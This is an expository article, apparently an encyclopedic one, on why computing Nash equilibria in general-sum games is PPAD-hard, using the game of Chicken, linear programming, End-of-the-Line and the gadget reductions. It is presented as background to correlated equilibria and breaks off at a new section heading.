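# Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria as Tractable Relaxations of Nash Equilibrium in General-Sum Games

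## Games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium are solution concepts in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices. A solution concept is a criterion for which ways of playing a game count as stable. In the standard one, Nash equilibrium, every player randomises independently and none can do better by changing strategy alone. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria also require that no player can gain by deviating, but they let the players' random choices depend on one another. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, trace the coarse version to a 1978 article by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial.

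Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but no efficient algorithm is known for finding one in general-sum games, where the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant and their interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. The problem is hard for the complexity class PPAD, which is good evidence that no such algorithm exists. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria relax the Nash equilibrium by removing one of its constraints. This makes them much easier to find, which is the reason for much of the interest in them.

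### Games in table form

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game as having a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function. This function assigns a number to every combination of actions, one action per player. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks a row, the other simultaneously picks a column, and the chosen cell contains both payoffs. Players prefer higher payoffs and, under uncertainty, compare their options by expected payoff.

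A player who picks one action for certain uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the player's actions, and these probabilities add up to 1. The usual example is rock-paper-scissors, where any pure strategy loses to an opponent who predicts it, but a player who picks each action with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against anyone.

When several players randomise, the object of interest is the probability of each combination of actions. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination, with no further restriction. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, call it a product distribution if each player $i$ has a mixed strategy $x_i$ such that, for every combination,

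$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n) = x_1(a_1)\, x_2(a_2) \cdots x_n(a_n).$$

This is ordinary statistical independence. One player's action carries no information about another's.

The support of a distribution is the set of combinations to which it gives positive probability. Independence restricts the support as well as the probabilities. If (top, right) and (bottom, left) both have positive probability under a product distribution, then the row player sometimes plays top and the column player sometimes plays left. Because they choose independently, (top, left) must also have positive probability, even if neither player wants that outcome.

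A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a product distribution in which every player's mixed strategy is a best response. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so any weight on an inferior action lowers the average. Nash concludes that in equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best response, so all of those actions have the same expected payoff.

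### Chicken

In the game of Chicken two drivers speed towards the same intersection, and each can yield or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by daring if the other yields (7 rather than 6) and by yielding if the other dares (2 rather than 0). So there are two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one driver dares and the other yields, and the payoffs are (7, 2) or (2, 7), depending on who dares.

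There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let $q$ be the probability that the other driver dares. Yielding then earns $6(1-q) + 2q = 6 - 4q$, and daring earns $7(1-q) = 7 - 7q$. A driver will mix only if these are equal, which happens when $3q = 1$. Each driver therefore dares with probability 1/3 and earns $6 - 4/3 = 14/3$, or about 4.67. Each driver's probability is determined by the *other* driver's payoffs, because it must make the other driver indifferent between daring and yielding.

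No other equilibria exist. If one driver plays a single action with certainty, the other has only one best response, so any such equilibrium is one of the pure equilibria. If both mix, the calculation above determines both probabilities.

In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers yield with probability 4/9, exactly one dares with probability 4/9 (2/9 for each driver), and they crash with probability 1/9. Crashes happen because the drivers randomize independently, so sometimes both dare at once.

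A nearly stable distribution is often enough. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, where payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing every payoff in Chicken by 7 puts the game on that scale. If both drivers yield for certain, either could gain 1/7 by daring instead (1 point before scaling), so mutual yielding is an ε-approximate equilibrium for any ε of at least 1/7. However, no exact equilibrium has both drivers yielding for certain. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) warn in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that, in general, an approximate equilibrium in this sense need not be close to an exact one.

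Chicken is small enough to solve by hand. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves in under two pages that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable map from a set to itself leaves some point unchanged. It shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick procedure for finding one.

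### What counts as efficient

In computer science, the standard meaning of "efficient" is that an algorithm runs in polynomial time: there are constants $c$ and $k$ such that, on every input of length $n$, it halts after at most $cn^k$ basic steps. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, compares $100n^2$ with $n!$, the number of ways to order $n$ things. The polynomial is larger at $n = 4$, but at $n = 10$ it is 10,000 against about 3.6 million, and at $n = 25$ it is 62,500 against more than $10^{25}$. Doubling a computer's speed lets an algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps handle inputs only one unit longer in the same time, whereas one that needs $n^2$ steps can handle inputs about 1.4 times as long.

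The input for a game is its payoff table. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, the table has $m^n$ cells, each holding $n$ payoffs. Chicken needs 8 numbers. With two actions per player, a ten-player game needs 10,240 numbers and a thirty-player game needs about 32 billion. "Polynomial in the size of the table" is therefore a lenient standard when there are many players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden complain that some multiplayer problems are easy only "for the wrong reason", because the input is already enormous.

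Whether a computer can find an equilibrium matters partly because an equilibrium is often meant as a prediction, and a prediction is hard to credit if the players have no feasible way of arriving at it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out several limits to this argument. Computation may not be the worst problem with the Nash equilibrium as a prediction, since a game like Chicken has several equilibria and the theory does not determine which one will be played. A fast algorithm also does not show that real players would reach an equilibrium, because people do not decide what to do by solving large systems of inequalities.

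### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy

There is a fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors. In these games, one player wins what the other loses, so a single matrix $A$ describes both players' payoffs. If the row player chooses row $i$ and the column player chooses column $j$, the row player receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player receives $-A_{ij}$.

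Suppose the row player has to announce a mixed strategy $x$ in advance. The column player will reply with whichever column is worst for the row player. Mixed replies can be ignored here, because an average over columns is never lower than the lowest of them. The row player should therefore choose $x$ to make the worst column as good as possible:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_i A_{ij}\, x_i \ \text{ for every column } j,$$

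with the $x_i$ non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a linear program. It maximises a linear function of the unknowns subject to linear constraints, and polynomial-time algorithms for such problems have existed since the 1970s.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the constraints are $v \le x_P - x_S$, $v \le x_S - x_R$ and $v \le x_R - x_P$. The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so $v$ cannot be positive. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when each move has probability 1/3.

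The column player's program finds the mixed strategy $y$ that puts the lowest possible cap $w$ on the row player's winnings. The two programs are duals, so $v = w$ at the optimum by linear programming duality. This is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in the 1920s by other means. The optimal strategies $x$ and $y$ form a Nash equilibrium. The row player cannot get more than $w$ against $y$, and the column player cannot push the row player below $v$ against $x$, so neither can improve. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is a pair of optimal strategies. All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore give the same payoffs, and a player can use a strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

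The two-player and zero-sum conditions both matter. Roughgarden notes that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander with a single action and a payoff equal to minus the total of the other two. Adding this bystander to Chicken does not change how the drivers should play, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as two-player general-sum games.

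### Where the linear program fails

In a general-sum game, the column player has a separate payoff matrix $B$ and no particular wish to hurt the row player. The worst-case reasoning above still gives the row player a guarantee, but the strategies that secure such guarantees need not form an equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, yielding guarantees a driver at least 2 and no strategy guarantees more, yet mutual yielding is not an equilibrium.

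One can try to write down the equilibrium conditions directly. Let $u_1$ be a number at least as large as the row player's payoff from every row against $y$, and let $u_2$ be at least as large as the column player's payoff from every column against $x$:

$$u_1 \ge \sum_j A_{ij}\, y_j \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad u_2 \ge \sum_i B_{ij}\, x_i \ \text{ for every } j.$$

So far everything is linear. The players' actual payoffs can never exceed $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the pair $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium exactly when, for some such $u_1$ and $u_2$, both limits are reached:

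$$u_1 + u_2 = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} + B_{ij})\, x_i\, y_j.$$

In a zero-sum game, $A_{ij} + B_{ij}$ is always zero, so the right-hand side vanishes and what remains is linear. In other games, the products $x_i y_j$ of two unknowns generally stay. In Chicken, if the drivers dare with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the right-hand side is $12 - 3a - 3b - 6ab$, and a linear program cannot include the last term. That term comes from assuming that the drivers choose independently, since otherwise the probability of a crash would not be $ab$.

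Roughgarden observes that in a two-player game, anyone who knew which actions each player uses in equilibrium could recover the exact probabilities by linear programming. Those sets of actions have to be guessed, however, and a player with 30 actions has about a billion possible sets, so two such players have about $10^{18}$ combinations. With three players, even a correct guess leaves equilibrium conditions that contain products of unknown probabilities, so they are no longer linear. Nash worked out a simplified three-player poker game with a single equilibrium, in which one of the probabilities is $(21 - \sqrt{321})/10$, about 0.308. This number is irrational, and a linear program with rational coefficients and a single solution always has a rational solution, so no such program could have produced this equilibrium.

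Another obstacle is that the set of Nash equilibria may not be convex, whereas the solutions of a linear program always form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In Chicken, averaging each driver's strategy across the two pure equilibria makes both drivers dare with probability 1/2. Against such an opponent, yielding earns 4 on average and daring earns 3.5, so each driver would rather yield for certain. The midpoint of the two equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, and the set is not convex.

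Averaging the joint distributions instead gives probability 1/2 to each of the two cells in which exactly one driver dares. This is not even a product distribution, because independent drivers who each dare half the time would reach every cell, including the crash, with probability 1/4.

The method that works for zero-sum games does not carry over to general-sum games, because the equations require the players to randomise independently. This does not prove that general-sum games are hard to solve. Many problems with non-convex solution sets have fast algorithms, and finding one equilibrium does not require describing them all.

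Players need not randomise independently. The half-and-half distribution just described is easy to produce if both drivers can see the same coin toss or traffic light. Aumann treats mixing as a special case of a more general way of randomising, in which each player acts on a random observation and the observations may or may not be independent. Without the independence requirement, the probability of each cell can be a separate unknown instead of a product of the players' individual probabilities. What do the players, and anyone trying to compute what they will do, gain and lose by giving up independence?

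## Why computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard

The computational benefit of letting players correlate their actions depends on how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which they randomize independently. Nobody has proved that this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but we can compare its difficulty with that of other problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. One turns any input of X into an input of Y, and the other turns any solution for that input of Y into a solution for the original input of X. A polynomial-time algorithm for Y would therefore give one for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. To argue that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard, we need a problem that seems hard and reduces to it.

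### Why NP-hardness does not fit

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by reducing an NP-hard problem to it. NP contains the search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In one of them, satisfiability (SAT), the input is a logical formula in true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that make it true or report that there are none. SAT is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it, and no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

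Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that SAT almost certainly does not reduce to computing a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden presents their argument for two-player games. A reduction from SAT would turn every formula into a game, and every equilibrium of that game into either values that make the formula true or, if there are none, the answer "no". If no values make the formula true, its game still has an equilibrium, because every game does, and in a two-player game some equilibrium is short enough to write down. Given that equilibrium, anyone could construct the game from the formula, check that neither player gains by deviating, and translate the equilibrium back to get "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short, easily checked proof that it has no solution.

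If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof of this kind, then NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. The obstacle to proving NP-hardness is that a game always has an equilibrium, while a SAT formula may have no solution. Without a guaranteed solution, equilibrium problems can be NP-hard. For example, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* notes that it is NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP) to find an equilibrium that gives a particular action positive probability, since there may not be one.

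Computing a Nash equilibrium belongs to TFNP, the class of NP search problems that always have a solution, as does factoring an integer. Ideally, it would also be complete for TFNP, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it. But TFNP does not seem to have complete problems, because its members have solutions for different reasons, such as number theory for factoring and topology for equilibria. Papadimitriou proposed classifying the problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. For Nash equilibrium, the argument is that a directed path that starts somewhere must end somewhere, and the corresponding class is PPAD, for "polynomial parity argument, directed version".

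### End-of-the-Line

PPAD has a defining problem, End-of-the-Line. Its nodes are the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The input consists of two Boolean circuits, $S$ for "successor" and $P$ for "predecessor", each of which takes in a node and puts out a node. There is an arrow from $x$ to a different node $y$ exactly when $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. Because both circuits have to agree, each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The input must also satisfy $P(0^n) = 0^n \neq S(0^n)$, so no arrow leads into the all-zeros node $0^n$. This is the known source. The task is to find a node $x$ such that

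$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad \text{or} \quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^n.$$

A node that meets the first condition has no arrow out, and one that meets the second has no arrow in and is not the known source. Nodes that both circuits map to themselves are isolated and do not count as solutions.

With $n = 3$ there are eight nodes, and the circuits might encode this graph:

$$000 \to 101 \to 011 \to 110, \qquad 001 \to 100, \qquad 010 \to 111 \to 010.$$

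The path from 000 ends at 110. Since $S(110) = 110$ and $P(110) = 011$, we have $P(S(110)) = 011 \neq 110$, so 110 is a solution. The second path adds two more solutions, its start 001 and its end 100, and the cycle adds none. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and excluding the known source 000 always leaves an odd number of solutions.

Following the arrows solves this example. With $n = 100$, the two circuits may still be quite small, but there are about $10^{30}$ nodes. A computer that took a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to walk a path through all of them, so the difficulty is finding an end without walking the path.

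A solution may be any end of any path. Finding the end of the particular path that starts at $0^n$ is apparently much harder, as Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*. That problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains NP. Even checking a proposed answer seems hard, because you can't tell from an end node which path it is on.

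A search problem is in PPAD if it reduces to End-of-the-Line, and it is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it. A PPAD-complete problem is both, so proving that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete requires reductions in both directions.

### From games to lines

The reduction from Nash equilibrium to End-of-the-Line follows the proof that equilibria exist. Nash's 1951 proof uses a map that moves the players' mixed strategies towards better actions. Let $x_j$ be the probability that a player gives to action $j$, and let $g_j$ be how much the player would gain by playing $j$ for certain, or zero if there is no gain. The map changes the probability to

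$$y_j = \frac{x_j + g_j}{1 + \sum_k g_k}.$$

In Chicken, if both drivers yield for certain, each earns 6 but could earn 7 by daring. The gain from daring is 1, so the map raises the probability of daring from 0 to $(0+1)/(1+1) = 1/2$. If both drivers dare with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the map leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The fixed points of this map are exactly the Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the map changes no probabilities. Conversely, at any point, each player plays with positive probability at least one action that earns no more than that player's average, so that action's gain is zero. The map divides the action's probability by $1 + \sum_k g_k$, so the probability stays the same only if every gain is zero. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed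 point, so an equilibrium exists.

The paths come from a proof of Brouwer's theorem. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* illustrates the proof for maps from a square to itself, because the strategy space is a square when two players have two actions each. In Chicken, the horizontal axis is one driver's probability of daring and the vertical axis is the other's. The proof divides the square into tiny triangles and colours each corner by the direction the map moves it: yellow for up and to the right, red for mainly down, and blue for mainly left. The map cannot move a point out of the square, so the bottom edge has no red, the left edge has no blue, and the top and right edges have no yellow.

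Sperner's lemma guarantees that any such colouring contains a triangle with corners of all three colours. The map moves nearby points in similar ways, so it can move the corners of a tiny triangle in such conflicting directions only if it barely moves them at all. Each corner is therefore an approximate fixed point, and so an approximate Nash equilibrium.

To prove the lemma, we treat each triangle as a room and each side with one red and one yellow end as a door. A triangle with all three colours has one door, a triangle with just red and yellow corners has two, and the rest have none. The rules for the edges allow doors to the outside only on the left edge, and an extra strip of triangles there can reduce them to exactly one. We enter through that door and leave each two-door room by its other door. This walk can never return to an earlier room or leave the square, and there are finitely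 many rooms, so it must end in a room with one door, which is a three-coloured triangle.

This walk is an instance of End-of-the-Line, with the triangles as nodes and the entrance as the known source. Each step has a direction because the walker always passes through doors with red on the same side. The circuits $S$ and $P$ compute the neighbouring triangles by applying Nash's map at the corners. The number of triangles grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy, but each step is easy to compute. In larger games the strategies form a higher-dimensional set, and *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* uses a similar walk through higher-dimensional versions of triangles. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is therefore in PPAD for any fixed number of players.

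### Why the accuracy ε has to be part of the problem

The walk finds only an approximate equilibrium, but this is not a serious limitation with two players. Once the supports are fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear, so a two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, which a computer can represent exactly.

With three players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Suppose each player has two actions, and let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that the first, second and third players choose their second action. If all three mix, each must be indifferent between their two actions. For the first player, this gives an equation of the form $a + bq + cr + dqr = 0$, which can in general be solved for $q$ as a ratio of two linear expressions in $r$. The second player's equation gives $p$ in the same form. Substituting both into the third player's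 equation and clearing the fractions gives, in general, a quadratic equation in $r$, whose solutions may contain square roots. This is how a number like Nash's $(21 - \sqrt{321})/10$ can arise from whole-number payoffs. In larger three-player games, according to Goldberg, the degree of the equations can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

No algorithm can write out an irrational number in full, so the standard problem is to find an ε-approximate equilibrium of a given game for a given ε > 0. An exact equilibrium is also an approximate one, so finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard. With three or more players, it is apparently harder. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) restates the known result that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP, a class that covers exact fixed points.

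### From lines back to games

Proving hardness requires a reduction in the other direction. Given the circuits $S$ and $P$, we must build a game in which every approximate equilibrium encodes an end of a line. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* does this in four steps.

To turn the lines into a continuous map, the reduction divides a cube into tiny cubelets and assigns each cubelet one of four colours. The colour determines how the map moves the cubelet's centre. Colours 1, 2 and 3 move it a small distance along the first, second and third axes respectively, and colour 0 moves it back by that distance along all three. The map interpolates between centres. No mixture of two or three of these directions cancels out, but an equal mixture of all four does, so approximate fixed points occur only near places where all four colours meet.

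Most of the interior has colour 0. Each node of the graph becomes a stretch of line through the cube, and each arrow joins two of these stretches. Colours 1, 2 and 3 surround the lines, so all four colours meet only where a line ends. The one exception is the end at the known source, where the colours on the walls of the cube prevent the four from meeting. In three dimensions, the lines can pass one another without touching. A circuit can compute the colour of a cubelet from its position and a few evaluations of $S$ and $P$.

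The next step is to compute this map using a small set of operations, such as addition, multiplication and comparison. Comparisons extract the binary digits of a point's coordinates, further operations compute the point's colour from those digits, and additions shift the point according to its colour.

The reduction represents each number in the calculation with a player $v$ who has two actions, 0 and 1. The number is $p[v]$, the probability that $v$ plays 1. Each operation has a gadget, a small group of players whose payoffs force the output player's probability to take the right value.

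Consider addition. The inputs are players $u_1$ and $u_2$, whose payoffs may depend on other parts of the game. The output player $v$ should have

$$p[v] = \min(1,\; p[u_1] + p[u_2]),$$

where the minimum is there because a probability cannot exceed 1. The gadget needs one helper, $w$. If $w$ plays 0, it earns 1 when $v$ plays 1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is $p[v]$. If $w$ plays 1, it earns 1 for each input player who plays 1, which is $p[u_1] + p[u_2]$ in expectation. Player $v$ earns 1 for playing the same action as $w$ and nothing otherwise.

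Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium $p[v]$ were larger than $p[u_1] + p[u_2]$. Then $w$ would earn more by playing 0 than by playing 1, so it would always play 0. To match $w$, $v$ would also always play 0, so $p[v]$ would be 0. But 0 cannot be larger than a sum of probabilities, so this case is impossible.

Now suppose that $p[v] < \min(1, p[u_1] + p[u_2])$. Then $w$ would earn more by playing 1 and would play it with certainty. To match $w$, $v$ would do the same, so $p[v]$ would be 1. But the minimum is at most 1, so this case is impossible too, and $p[v]$ must equal the minimum.

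For example, if the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, then $p[v]$ has to be 0.7. If $p[v]$ were 0.8, $w$ would switch to 0 and $v$ would follow, and if it were 0.5, $w$ would switch to 1 and $v$ would again follow. At 0.7, $w$ is indifferent and can play each action half the time, which makes $v$ indifferent too, so neither gains by changing strategy.

The gadget also tolerates small errors. The proof uses a strict kind of approximate equilibrium, called well-supported, in which every action a player uses earns within ε of the best one. The same argument then shows that $p[v]$ is within ε of the correct value. An algorithm can convert an ordinary approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one in polynomial time, with some loss of accuracy.

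For multiplication, player $w$ earns 1 from action 1 only if both inputs play 1. Its expected payoff from that action is $p[u_1]\,p[u_2]$ because the inputs randomise independently. If each input played 1 with probability 1/2 but they always matched, the expected payoff would be 1/2 instead of 1/4. Addition also depends on independence. Player $w$ can compare overall probabilities only because its own action carries no information about the other players' actions.

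Comparison is harder to implement. A gadget can output 1 when $x < y$ and 0 when $x > y$, but its output can be anything when the two are equal. No gadget can avoid this. If one always output 1 for a tie, a game could use it to set a player's probability $p$ to the result of comparing $p$ with 1/2. Then $p$ would have to be 1 if $p \le 1/2$ and 0 if $p > 1/2$, which is impossible, so the game would have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. The proof therefore computes the map at many nearby points and averages the results, so that a few wrong comparisons have little effect.

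Three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. The gadgets compute where the map sends this point, and copying gadgets force the three players' coordinates to equal the result. In any approximate equilibrium, the three players therefore represent an approximate fixed point, which lies near an end of a line.

The game now has a player for every operation, and the next step reduces it to a game with few players. The full payoff table would be far too large to write down, but each player's payoff depends on the actions of only a few others, so a small number of "lawyers" can play on behalf of the original players. A lawyer with $m$ clients has $2m$ actions, each of which names a client and one of that client's two actions. The relative probabilities that the lawyer assigns to a client's two actions represent that client's mixed strategy.

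Clients who affect each other's payoffs, or who both affect the same third client, must have different lawyers, and three lawyers are enough. Each lawyer might prefer to put most of their probability on their most profitable clients, so the lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors that forces each to divide their probability almost equally among their clients.

Two lawyers suffice if no gadget multiplies two variable quantities. In the addition gadget, $w$'s payoff is a sum of separate contributions from $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$. One lawyer can therefore represent all three, even though it acts for only one client at a time, and the other lawyer can represent the helpers. In the multiplication gadget, the payoff depends on the joint actions of $u_1$ and $u_2$, which a single lawyer cannot reproduce because it never acts for both at once.

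### How the results arrived

In his 1994 article on PPAD, Papadimitriou proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points in three dimensions is PPAD-complete and that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. Whether finding a Nash equilibrium was also PPAD-hard remained open for more than a decade. In September 2005, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved PPAD-hardness for games with four or more players in the first version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. By November, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had extended the result to three-player games in *Three-Player Games Are Hard* (2005), and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng had done the same independently with a different proof.

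Many people expected two-player games to be easier, because they have rational equilibria and the step that divides the clients among lawyers did not seem to work with only two lawyers. But within months, Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium in two-player games is also PPAD-complete. Their key observation was that the construction works without multiplying variables.

These early theorems concern exact equilibria or an ε exponentially small in the size of the game. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) extended the two-player result to inverse-polynomial ε, meaning $n^{-c}$ for a game with $n$ actions per player and any constant $c > 0$. The proof uses cubes with many dimensions and few cubelets along each side, so the players need less precision to identify a cubelet. Therefore, unless PPAD equals P, no algorithm can find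 ε-approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/ε$. Proving hardness for a constant ε, such as 0.01, needs different techniques.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published the best-known algorithm for two-player games in 1964, before any of this work. It follows a path much like those in End-of-the-Line. In one picture of it, which Goldberg describes, one player gets such a large bonus for a particular action that the player is bound to choose it. The game then has an obvious equilibrium, in which the other player makes the best reply. The algorithm reduces the bonus to zero while keeping track of the equilibrium as it moves.

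In Chicken, a large bonus to the row driver for daring makes that driver dare and the column driver yield. This is still an equilibrium without the bonus, so the algorithm finishes at once. In other games, the algorithm can keep the equilibrium moving continuously only by raising the bonus again for a while, perhaps many times.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm always finds an equilibrium and appears to be fast in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which it takes exponentially many steps. This is only weak evidence that the problem itself is hard, since the simplex algorithm for linear programming also has an exponential worst case, yet other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. PPAD-hardness is a reason to doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for computing Nash equilibria. The evidence is stronger for the specific equilibria that Lemke–Howson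 finds, because Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that computing any of them is PSPACE-complete.

### How good is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

PPAD-hardness implies that a problem is intractable only if some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved. PPAD lies between P and NP, so PPAD-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time if P equals NP, and possibly even if it doesn't. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, partly for this reason and partly because researchers had identified only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

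One kind of evidence concerns black-box algorithms, which can evaluate a map at chosen points but cannot inspect how it works. In one dimension, such an algorithm can approximate a fixed point quickly. If the map moves the left end of an interval to the right and the right end to the left, the algorithm can test the midpoint, keep the half in which the direction still changes, and repeat. Chen and colleagues recount that Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that any black-box algorithm in two dimensions needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case, and that later work extended this result to randomised and quantum algorithms.

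These lower bounds are unconditional, but they do not cover algorithms that examine the circuits or the payoff table. This gap matters because linear programming, which works directly with the payoffs, quickly finds the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and these are also fixed points of Nash's map. A comparable method is unlikely for End-of-the-Line because $S$ and $P$ can be any circuits, and there is no known general way to determine an arbitrary circuit's long-run behaviour from its description.

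Cryptography addresses this gap, because it aims to make programs whose secrets stay hidden even from someone who can read the code. Roughgarden cites a series of papers proving that PPAD is hard if certain strong cryptographic assumptions hold. This evidence covers every algorithm, but it would be more convincing if it rested on a weaker assumption. If some problem in NP is hard on typical inputs, then so is some problem in TFNP, and Roughgarden lists the corresponding statement for PPAD as an open problem. Assuming only that P differs from NP is unlikely to be enough, for the same reason that computing a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard.

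As of 2026, no one has proved that PPAD differs from P. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, a question that The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved on 28 November. A few days earlier, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that this result leaves P versus NP open.

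There is no sign of a collapse in the other direction either. That November, *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* still listed two-player Nash equilibrium as PPAD-complete. In September, *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) had shown that a more restrictive version of the problem is complete for PPADS, an apparently larger class. In a typical game, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1; in Chicken, the two pure equilibria have +1 and the mixed one has −1. Requiring a positive index is like accepting only nodes with no arrow out as solutions to End-of-the-Line, and that version of End-of-the-Line defines PPADS.

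Researchers have looked for fast algorithms for fixed points and equilibria for decades without success, and many take this as a sign that none exist. This traditional argument for the hardness of PPAD became weaker in 2026, because AI systems have now solved a number of problems that people had failed to solve for as long. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses several of these results, including an OpenAI proof that colouring the plane so that points one unit apart always differ takes at least six colours. The black-box bounds and the cryptographic results do not depend on this argument.

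### Markets and typical games

If PPAD is hard, no ordinary computer can find Nash equilibria efficiently in general, and Jain argues that markets therefore cannot find them either. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* defends this inference on the grounds that groups of rational players are unlikely to be more powerful than computers. Chen and colleagues also deduce from their theorem that it is PPAD-hard to compute the prices at which supply equals demand in the standard Arrow–Debreu model of an economy.

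PPAD-hardness is about the worst case. The games in the proof encode circuits, and real economic situations may look nothing like them, so they may be easier to solve. Some results support this. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that when payoffs are random, an algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player game in polynomial time on average. Polynomial-time algorithms can also find approximate equilibria, to any constant accuracy, in anonymous games with a fixed number of actions. In these games, players care how many others choose each action but not who they are.

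But games with random payoffs are not typical of economic life either. A better test is to start with an arbitrary game and add a little random noise to each payoff, which makes the game easy only if its difficulty depends on exact numbers. The simplex algorithm runs in polynomial time under this test, which helps to explain why it works so well in practice. Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm for finding a two-player Nash equilibrium does so unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. This is because an equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and finding approximate equilibria is already hard.

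Nash equilibria can be hard to compute even when payoffs are simple. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and few are 1. Finding an approximate equilibrium with inverse-polynomial ε is still PPAD-hard when each row and column of the payoff tables may contain up to three 1s, but it can be done in polynomial time when the limit is two.

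The objection that PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result therefore holds only for a particular class of games that someone has shown to be easy. PPAD-hardness undermines the use of Nash equilibrium as a prediction for games in general when the only justification is a theorem that an equilibrium exists. It does not imply that any given market will fail to reach equilibrium.

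## How far the hardness extends to approximate Nash equilibria

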